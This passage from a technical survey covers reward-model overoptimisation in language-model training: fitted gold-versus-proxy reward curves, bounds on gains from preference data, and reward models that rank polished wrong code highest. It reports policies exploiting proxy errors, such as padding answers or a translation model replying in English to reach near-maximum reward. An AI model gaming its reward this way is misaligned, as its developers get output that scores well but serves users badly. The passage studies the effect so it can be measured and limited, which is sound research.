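$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by half a point. Search is then less efficient than it looks, but it doesn't lower the expected gold score. Gold scores fell in the experiment, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

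Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as answers padded far beyond the usual length. They think $\alpha$ reflects the loss to simple noise and $\beta$ mostly reflects failures on these unfamiliar outputs. On an online forum, one commenter doubted that the two effects separate so neatly, and a respondent conceded that the division is "a bit blurry" outside a subset of simple noise.

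### Where each curve peaks

The peak of the gold curve is the useful limit for that proxy and policy. For best-of-n, setting the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the derivative is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

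With invented best-of-n coefficients of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 draws. The peak score is 1.0, which is one standard deviation because Gao and colleagues rescale gold scores to have a variance of 1. The formula gives a score of 0.79 with sixteen draws, and reaching the peak takes nearly ninety times as many.

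Past the peak, the score falls slowly at first, because the best-of-n curve is a parabola in $d$ and $d$ grows very slowly with $n$. The score is still 0.93 at 60,000 draws, and it doesn't return to zero until $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion draws. A developer who overshoots the best $n$ by a factor of two or three would hardly notice the drop in score, at least with an untuned policy, and the wasted compute would matter more.

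With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.24$ for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.08 when $d = 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20. The location of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients because they appear in an exponent. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.20 moves the peak to a divergence of 55 and raises it to 1.48. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning stayed about the same across proxy sizes, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore allows much more training before the gold score starts to fall.

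The invented numbers match the measurements in one respect. In both, training used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Best-of-n only reweights the starting policy's outputs, and its divergence grows roughly as $\log n$. Each training step changes the policy left by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this change is unrelated to reward, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

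The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Training at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it eventually peaked at a higher gold score. For a tuned model, the average proxy score is therefore a better guide to how close the gold score is to its peak than how far training has moved the model. If training has brought the average proxy score to the point where the gold score peaks, search would probably push the selected answers past it. This is an extrapolation, because the curves describe each method used alone.

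A penalty on KL divergence didn't change the limit. At any given KL distance, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalised policies had higher proxy scores at that distance, so their proxy scores overstated their quality by more. Gao and colleagues saw signs that this result depends on the training settings, and they trust it less than their other findings.

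They also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. Suppose a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the example, four stages would add about 1.5 to a score of 1.08 without going any further from the starting policy. The gain in practice will probably be smaller, because this figure is calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured, and Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail when the stages become short.

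### Better policies gain less and risk as much

A stronger policy begins with better answers, so optimisation improves them less. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak. They saw a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both. So the larger policy had less to gain from optimisation, but too much optimisation could harm it about as much as the smaller one.

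This partly resembles the position of a developer whose model is already good. But the larger policy was better because it was larger, and neither policy had yet been trained against the proxy. A model that training has raised to the same quality may already have used up some of the safe distance. The experiments also compared only two policy sizes, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### The curve in later experiments

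The reinforcement learning formula also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures how often GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, prefers such a policy's answers to the human ones in a dataset. The formula $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The pattern evidently doesn't depend on measuring performance with a gold score.

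An experiment may show no peak within the range it covers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a test of online DPO, a direct alignment method that learns from pairs of the policy's own recent outputs, at five penalty weights from 0.1 down to 0.002. The policies were rated using Elo, which converts wins in head-to-head comparisons into points. Weakening the penalty raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so the weakest penalty gave the best result.

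The corresponding KL divergences, after smoothing, were only 0.06 and 0.89, while best-of-n in the original experiment reached about 10. Divergences from different methods aren't directly comparable, but these policies seem to have stayed close to where they began, so the still-rising gold score is compatible with a peak at a higher divergence. The result suggests that a developer who keeps the penalty strong for fear of overoptimisation may stop too early and give up most of the available gain.

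### How much search the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data and found that more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did no better than making one. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't vary with the amount of data as cleanly as they did with model size, so the experiments gave no formula for how the useful limit depends on it.

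*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models a large collection of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A dataset records which response is better in each of $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the later prompt. The reference policy picks a relevant response without regard to reward, so its average gold reward is $\mu$.

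An optimised policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its KL divergence from the reference stays within a budget $K$. Its average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log(1 + 2pM)$ sets the limit. While $K$ is smaller, more optimisation can raise the gold reward, at best with the square root of the divergence. This matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1 + 2pM)$, a larger budget can't raise the bound because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

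#### The limit from the KL budget

The proof handles the two quantities separately. For the budget, it relies on a general inequality. If $P$ and $Q$ are two distributions and $f$ is any quantity with the averages below, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$$

A quantity can have a high average under $P$ only if $P$ is far from $Q$ or if high values are already fairly common under $Q$. Let $P$ describe the optimised policy's choices and $Q$ the reference policy's, and let $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. The reference policy ignores reward, so its choices have normally distributed rewards, and the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Substituting this and dividing by $t$ gives

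$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This limit would hold even for a policy chosen using the exact gold rewards.

#### The limit from the data

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses and no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the dataset gains nothing on average. At best, a policy can choose the best relevant response in the dataset, and on average at most $2pM$ of the responses there are relevant.

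Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i - \mu)}$ over the relevant responses. Each term in the sum averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is itself at least 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\,(1 + 2pM)$$

The exponential function curves upwards, so $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ can't exceed the left-hand side, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

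$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1 + 2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1 + 2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$. The argument holds however the comparisons are used, so a cleverer way of training the reward model can't avoid this bound.

#### How close a policy can get

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come reasonably close to the bound. Their policy compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals the full ranking. With 100,000 comparisons, it can rank 447 responses, and if all are relevant, the best averages about $3.0\sigma$ above the mean. The upper bound for the same number of comparisons is $4.9\sigma$. When $K$ and the number of relevant comparisons are both large, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. With noisy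 annotators, the result has the same form, but a policy needs more comparisons to approach the bound.

The proxy in this construction scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. These scores are correct on average for whichever responses a policy selects, so searching harder against the proxy raises the gold reward to a plateau and never lowers it. The theory explains why gains stop, but not the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Those must come from differences between a trained reward model and this ideal one.

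### What the limit means for search

The table gives the limit for two dataset sizes and two values of $p$. The last column gives the number of best-of-n draws, roughly $5.4pM$, that would use up the corresponding KL budget.

| Comparisons | Relevant share $p$ | Limit on the gain | KL budget at the limit | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | $4.94\sigma$ | 12.2 | 544,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 | $5.08\sigma$ | 12.9 | 1.1 million |
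| 100,000 | 0.001 | $3.26\sigma$ | 5.3 | 545 |
| 200,000 | 0.001 | $3.46\sigma$ | 6.0 | 1,090 |

With $p = 1$, doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 3%. Raising it by 10% would take 13 times as much data. Extra data helps a little more when few comparisons are relevant to each prompt, but even with $p = 0.001$, doubling the data raises the limit by only 6%.

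In principle, a developer should increase optimisation with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. With $p = 1$, no practical best-of-n system would come near the limit. With $p = 0.001$, a few hundred draws would reach it. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for predicting how the limit grows than for locating it.

The data limit covers everything a system derives from one set of comparisons, so it also applies to tuned models. Training a policy on a reward model and then searching with the same reward model uses the same information twice. The combined gain over the original policy can't exceed the limit, however the developer divides the optimization between training and search.

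Suppose $M = 100{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$, so the KL budget at the limit is 5.3. Best-of-16 from the original policy uses only 1.8 of it. If training has already reproduced best-of-64, adding best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original policy, with a divergence of 5.9. This exceeds the budget, so the system is past the point where its preference data can support any further gain.

### Testing the formula

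Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a much larger gold model than the original experiment used, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of questions people had asked chatbots, about a third of them on coding, and sampled 600 responses to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Splitting these into 300 separate pairs per prompt gave up to 300,000 comparisons.

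For each proxy size, the smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest covered all 1,000 prompts. For testing, the researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They ran best-of-n on these responses, found the highest average gold score at any $n$, and examined how that peak changed with $M$.

They fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the peaks for ten datasets of different sizes. For proxies trained on noise-free labels, the curve explained between 97% and 99% of the variation ($R^2$). For the 0.6-billion proxy, this fit can be compared with those of other curves.

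| Curve fitted to the peak gold score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $a + b\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $a + b\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $a + bM$ | 0.571 |

The measurements clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for this proxy, though the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies on noise-free labels. The choice between these two forms matters little for planning. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add about 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 if the peak follows $\sqrt{\log M}$, and about 37% if it follows $\log M$. If it followed $\sqrt{M}$, the same step would more than triple that improvement.

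The pattern held when the researchers added noise by drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This changed about a third of the labels, but the fit fell only to about 95% or 96%. The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, the ideal form of training with a KL penalty, although they calculated the tilted policy by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses rather than training a policy.

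### How far the evidence supports the explanation

The fits support the conclusion that more preference data moves the useful limit slowly, but they are weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. In the experiment, every test prompt and response was new, yet the proxies ranked the responses well enough to raise the gold score. They had learned something general about good answers, which the theory can represent only by treating similar responses as identical.

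The researchers put each response into only one comparison, which makes the mismatch plainer. Under the theory's assumptions, such a dataset shows only which response won each pair, and a winner averages just $0.56\sigma$ above the mean. Choosing among winners adds nothing, because they are indistinguishable. The peak would therefore be no higher with 300,000 comparisons than with 600, but the measured peak kept rising. That rise must come from generalisation across responses, and the theory doesn't explain why it should follow $\sqrt{\log M}$.

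The experiment also left the predicted cut-off in $K$ mostly untested. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8. With $p = 1$, only proxies trained on fewer than about 1,500 comparisons would reach their limit within that range. With a smaller $p$, the other proxies could reach it too, but the researchers didn't estimate $p$. They measured how the height of the peak depends on $M$, and only the proof supports the claim that the best KL budget grows as $\log(pM)$.

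The proof also assumes that rewards are normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues checked four test prompts and found that the gold scores for all four had a longer tail of low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Their formula still fitted the averages.

### Limits of a gold reward model

A gold model's scores can differ from human judgment. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the answer about potholes slightly above "A sponge", which most people would pick. An experiment that treats the gold score as the truth counts choosing the pothole answer as a success for search.

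In the forum discussion, Gao and colleagues distinguish several gaps between a reward model and what people want. A reward model can fail to fit its training data, and it can fail on outputs unlike that data. These experiments measure both. The data can also misrepresent what people want, for instance when annotators prefer an answer that only looks right. The experiments can't measure this, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues think this last gap may account for most of the difficulty.

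The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes. When search finds an answer that exploits a weakness they share, both scores rise and the experiment records an improvement. In the published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues say that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, and both used the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used proxies at most about a seventeenth of the size of their gold model and from a different family, which should reduce the problem without removing it. In practice, search could stop being useful earlier than either experiment suggests.

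Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues trained a policy against a proxy and then ran best-of-n on it with the same proxy, so their experiments did not directly test search on a model already near its ceiling. Gao and colleagues started from policies trained only on demonstrations. Aouad and colleagues used an instruction-tuned reference policy that had not been tuned on their proxies.

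Both groups also drew the answers in their comparisons from the starting policy, so the proxies trained on the same kind of output they would score during search. A tuned model gives different answers, and a proxy trained on the old ones may rank the new ones less reliably. For the developer with the average of 9.5, the gold curves can't establish how well the reward model orders sixteen answers that all score close to 10.

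## How well reward models rank their highest-scored answers

Researchers can test a reward model without a gold model by using mathematics problems and programming exercises, because computers can check the answers. They collect many answers to each problem, score them all with the reward model, and count how many of the highest-scored answers are correct.

### Why average accuracy says little about search

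Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the better of two answers higher. A reward model that ordered the base model's answers perfectly, except within the best tenth, where its order was random, would have a pairwise accuracy of 99.5%. Only 1% of random pairs contain two answers from the best tenth, and the reward model would rank half of those correctly.

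If training against this reward model reproduces best-of-64, about 99.9% of the tuned model's answers come from what was the best tenth of the original model's answers. On pairs of these answers, the same reward model has an accuracy of 50.1%, and best-of-16 does almost no better than a single draw, because the tuned model rarely produces the answers that the reward model could tell apart.

A reward model's error matters for search only when it changes which answer scores highest, so adding a constant to every score does no harm, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

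To describe accuracy at each level of score, let $Q(u)$ be the probability that an answer at score percentile $u$ is correct, where the percentile is among the policy's own answers to the same prompt. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\; n u^{n-1}\, du$$

which uses the same weights as the earlier comparison of tuned and base models. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this formula to show how much can depend on a few answers. With 64 draws, nearly half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A defect confined to the top hundredth of scores can therefore lower the accuracy of best-of-64 by as much as 47 percentage points, while changing the accuracy of a random answer by at most one point.

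They also prove that accuracy can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and that the accuracy curve changes direction no more often than $Q$ does. The value of one more draw depends most on the slope of $Q$ near percentile $n/(n+1)$, so a fall in $Q$ around the 95th percentile matters most at about 19 draws, and one around the 99th at about 99. A developer who tests only four draws therefore learns almost nothing about either fall.

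### When wrong answers have the longer tail

Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scored correct answer outscores the highest-scored wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats search as a competition between the upper tails of the two groups' score distributions. With few draws, the top-scored answer tends to come from the group with the higher average score, but with many draws it comes from the group with the longer upper tail.

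For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are correct. Correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. About 15.9% of correct answers score above 2, compared with 9.1% of wrong ones. The shares above 3 are equal, at 2.3%. Above 5, wrong answers are about 14 times as common as correct ones. Drawing more answers pushes the highest score up toward the range where wrong answers are more common.

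| Draws | Accuracy using the reward model | Accuracy with a perfect picker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 64% | 94% |
| 16 | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 21% | over 99.9% |

Yano and colleagues estimate where the turn comes by asking when the two maxima meet. The maximum of $n$ normal draws is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Setting this equal for correct answers (subscript $c$) and wrong ones (subscript $w$) gives

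$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

In the example, $n^*$ is $e^2$, or about 7, and accuracy actually peaks between four and eight draws. The formula gives only a rough estimate because it uses an approximation that is inaccurate for small $n$ and ignores the proportion of correct answers.

If training against this reward model has reproduced best-of-4, the same numbers imply that the tuned model's single answers are correct 64% of the time. Best-of-16 from the tuned model is equivalent to best-of-64 from the base model, so its accuracy is 50%. Best-of-16 therefore lowers the tuned model's accuracy by 14 points, whereas it raises the base model's by 11.

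#### How often this happens with real reward models

To find out how common the pattern is, Yano and colleagues took an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming-contest benchmark. The researchers scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-$n$ by repeatedly drawing $n$ answers from each set of 10,000.

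Correct answers had the higher average score in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of cases, correct answers had the higher average and wrong answers had the larger variance, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall with more search in the normal model. The reverse combination, where search hurts at first and helps later, occurred in 1.4% of cases.

Average accuracy kept rising with more search, although these figures suggest that search should go wrong on most problems. With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on a group of problems where search did harm. Any group selected because search failed on it must show some decline, so the size of the drop is less informative than the fact that it was not visible in the overall average.

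At least two reasons explain why so many problems can meet the condition without showing a decline. The crossover may be far out of reach, since $n^*$ grows very quickly when the two standard deviations are close. Variance is also a poor measure of the upper tail when scores are lopsided. For answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, to the grade-school problems of GSM8K, all six reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Much of the extra variance came from wrong answers with very low scores, which can't be the top-scored answer. The 70.8% figure therefore probably overstates the risk of a decline.

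Chat training may make the crossover happen after fewer draws. On the harder MATH problems, the scores that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B gave to answers from Pythia-12B, which has no chat training, had a variance of 9.6 for correct answers and 11 for wrong ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the variances were 3.7 and 8.1. With the reported means and variances, the formula puts the crossover at around 70 draws for Llama and far beyond any feasible number for Pythia. The ratio of wrong-answer variance to correct-answer variance was higher for Llama with five of the six reward models. But the two language models differ in much more than chat training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

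### Measuring accuracy at the top of the range

Search depends on the highest-scored answers, but variance describes the whole range of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues measure the highest-scored answers directly with a metric called the tail excess. For each prompt, they take 32 answers, find the fraction correct among the four highest-scored, and subtract the fraction correct among all 32, then average the differences over prompts. If 60% of all answers are correct but only 50% of the top four are, the tail excess is −0.10, and a random answer is more likely to be correct than one from the top four.

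They applied this to all 65 combinations of 13 learned reward models and five tasks from a public benchmark called PPE. The tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general exam questions, instruction following and short Python programs. Each task had about 510 prompts, and the answers came from four chat models released in 2024.

The tail excess was negative in only six combinations, all on the programming task, MBPP+. The table gives their results, with the loss measured from the best number of draws to 32 draws.

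| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess | Best number of draws | Loss by 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |

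For four of these reward models, the best policy was not to search at all. One of them, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem. The evidence is weaker for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B, where limiting the number of draws gave no statistically significant gain after correction for multiple testing.

The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. They were less likely to contain worked examples or checks. These differences don't prove that the reward models were responding to any of these features.

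#### How well tail excess predicts the loss

A measure calculated from the same answers as the loss would look better than it is, so Gui, Shao and colleagues split the prompts into two halves. They calculated the tail excess on one half and, if it was negative, chose a cap on the number of draws, then checked on the other half whether the cap helped. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test. The chosen cap gave a clear gain in nine of the 130 tests, and eight of those nine were on MBPP+.

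Tail excess picked out these nine very well. About 98% of the time, it was lower in a test where the cap helped than in one where it didn't (an AUC of 0.983). It predicted the size of the gain much less well, with a rank correlation of only 0.25. The spread of the top scores, which needs no correctness labels, did worse than guessing at picking out the nine, with an AUC of 0.355.

Pairwise accuracy did almost as well as tail excess, with an AUC of 0.972, and the difference is within the statistical error. All six failing reward models had a pairwise accuracy below 54% on MBPP+, so a developer who measured it on that task would have been warned. The two measures can still disagree. A simulated reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet the quality of the selected output peaked at 32 draws and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations at 512. None of the 13 real reward models had good pairwise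 accuracy on a task but ranked its highest-scored answers there poorly. In this data, the practical danger was averaging accuracy across tasks, which could hide the failure on code.

#### The same reward model on different policies

The MBPP+ results also depended on which model wrote the programs. For programs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130, and accuracy at 32 draws was 1.1 points below its peak. For programs from Claude 3 Haiku, the tail excess was −0.127, and accuracy at 32 draws was 17.8 points below its peak. The other five reward models in the table also had a positive tail excess for programs from some models and a negative one for programs from others.

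One plausible explanation is that weaker models write many obviously broken programs, which a reward model can easily score low, while stronger models' mistakes look like good code. Gui, Shao and colleagues didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a tuned model is a new policy, so if a reward model ranks the base model's highest-scored answers well, that is only weak evidence that it will do the same for the tuned model's answers.

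The format of the input can also affect accuracy. In a separate experiment, the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. When it received the question and answer in the usual chat format, accuracy showed no clear fall as the number of answers rose to 256. When it received only the answer, presented as a user's message, accuracy peaked at four answers and then fell by 6 points. The fall almost disappeared when the researchers restored the chat format and used a placeholder for the question. The missing question therefore can't have been the only cause, and the unusual format probably contributed.

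### Maximum marks and ties

Reward models that produce a continuous score rarely give their top answers the same score. In the PPE data, the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers tied for only 7% of prompts in the typical combination. Language models that grade on a fixed scale tie much more often. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (*GRRM*, 2026) had two of them, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, grade translations from seven test sets.

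| Grader | Share given the maximum, graded singly | Share given the maximum, graded as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28% to 64% | 22% to 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% to 47% | 3% to 13% |

The ranges show variation across the test sets. At the 64% rate, about ten of sixteen draws would receive the maximum mark, and best-of-16 would return one of them at random. If marks were independent, all four translations in a group of four would receive the maximum 17% of the time. In practice it must happen more often, because some sentences are easier to translate and full marks cluster on those.

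Policy gradient training slows down when scores are close together, and identical marks can stop it altogether. Yang and colleagues study a policy gradient method called GRPO, which replaces each output's score $r_i$ with its standing among other outputs for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If every translation receives 10, the numerator is zero for all of them and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if one translation is plainly better.

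Showing the grader the whole group of candidates at once helped it tell them apart. Gemini's average ranking accuracy rose from 56.2% to 70.1%, and from 51.3% to 88.9% on sentences full of idiom and slang, where the grader had to rank an expert's translation above a model's. This measure counts a tie as an error whenever the true ranks differ, so part of the improvement comes from the grader giving fewer ties.

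Some of the ties may have been correct, since Yang and colleagues found that human scores for randomly chosen translations also clustered near the top of the scale. To make the ranking test meaningful, they built each group from the human-scored sets and included the best-rated and worst-rated candidates. Candidates from a good tuned model would be much closer in quality, so ranking accuracy on them would probably be lower.

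A policy can also earn a near-maximum average reward while performing badly on some tasks. One translation model was trained against a reward model that graded translations one at a time, and its reward approached the ceiling early in training. On translation from English into seven other European languages, its average score from a separate judge fell from 65.7 to 8.2 because it tended to answer in English. Its Chinese-to-English translation improved slightly over the same training.

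### Ties, noise and a preference for wrong answers

Suppose a tuned model answers correctly 80% of the time and all sixteen of its answers to each question score close to 10. If they all score exactly 10, or if the small differences in score have nothing to do with correctness, best-of-16 effectively picks one at random and is correct 80% of the time, no better than generating a single answer. If wrong answers tend to score slightly higher than correct ones, accuracy drops below 80% and is likely to drop further with each additional answer.

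Ties and noise among a reward model's highest scores do less harm when the model generating the answers is untuned. Many of that model's answers are poor and score clearly lower, so search still helps by avoiding them, until a batch usually contains several top answers that the reward model cannot reliably rank. A tuned model may produce such batches from the start. If the reward model favours wrong answers at the very top of its range, this can also go unnoticed with an untuned model, because small batches seldom contain those answers.

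Whether noise in a reward model acts like a harmful preference depends on the kind of noise. Independent normal noise makes search less efficient but not harmful, as the earlier calculation with gold scores showed. Gui, Shao and colleagues extend the analysis to other kinds of independent noise, assuming the true reward has a maximum. With Laplace noise, whose tails shrink exponentially, the quality of the selected output levels off between the average and the maximum.

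If the reward model's errors have heavier tails, as in Student's t-distribution, the highest scores eventually come almost entirely from unusually large errors. Extreme scores then carry no information about quality, so search loses its earlier gains and the selected output is on average only as good as a single draw. A more accurate reward model delays this but doesn't prevent it. In one simulation with heavy-tailed noise, quality peaked at 12 draws when the correlation between score and true reward was 0.5, and at 32 draws when it was 0.95.

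Selecting the highest-scored answer favors wrong answers when the reward model's noise is larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Each error is still as likely to be negative as positive, but the largest positive errors fall on bad outputs, so selection picks those outputs, as in the two-normal example. Selection can therefore return mostly wrong answers at large $n$ even when the reward model is right on average about every kind of answer.

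The three failures need different fixes. A finer scale or a side-by-side comparison may break ties, as it did for translations. Averaging several independent gradings reduces noise. Neither removes a consistent preference for polished mistakes. Addressing that requires sampling fewer answers, selecting among them less aggressively, or using a better reward model.

### What checkable tasks leave open

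Yano and colleagues restrict their claims to problems with verifiable answers. A chat developer usually has no list of correct answers and cares about degrees of quality. Sixteen replies to a request for advice may all be acceptable but differ in tone, length or how well they suit the person asking. Sorting them into correct and incorrect would ignore most of the differences the reward model is supposed to measure.

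Results on checkable tasks transfer poorly to other tasks. The six reward models that failed on MBPP+ had no negative tail excess on the other four tasks, so good results in mathematics didn't predict the results on code, and they can't be expected to predict the results on advice either. Polish, for example, is a distraction in a program that fails its tests, but it may be part of what the user wants in a letter, and it may hide a false statement in a medical explanation.

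Human ratings can replace automatic checks, but raters may share the reward model's weaknesses, as a gold model may. Automatic tests of programs don't have this problem, which makes measurements on code unusually trustworthy but also hard to reproduce in other domains.

Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores for a prompt, treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops drawing once it passes the estimated crossover. For four reward models at the largest budget, 8,192 draws, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the draws and left overall accuracy about the same or slightly higher. But the rule's assumption was false in 11.1% of cases, where wrong answers had the higher mean, and a developer can't identify those cases without labels. For open-ended requests, the two curves might separate long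 replies from short ones instead of good from bad.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that an accuracy curve measured up to a given number of draws cannot rule out a fall at higher numbers. Their PPE results stop at 32 draws, so a positive tail excess there doesn't show that 256 would be safe. For a tuned model that has reproduced best-of-16 from the base model, a test of 32 base-model draws covers only two of the tuned model's own draws.

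## Best-of-n added to tuned language models

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested best-of-n search directly on a tuned model in *WebGPT*, with people as the judges. They trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model issues commands to search the web, follow links and quote passages, then writes a paragraph-length answer with references. Almost all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

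### The WebGPT experiment

The researchers first made their base model by training GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then had people compare about 21,500 pairs of model answers, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. They used this reward model both to select the best of 4, 16 or 64 sampled answers (best-of-n) and to provide the reward for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

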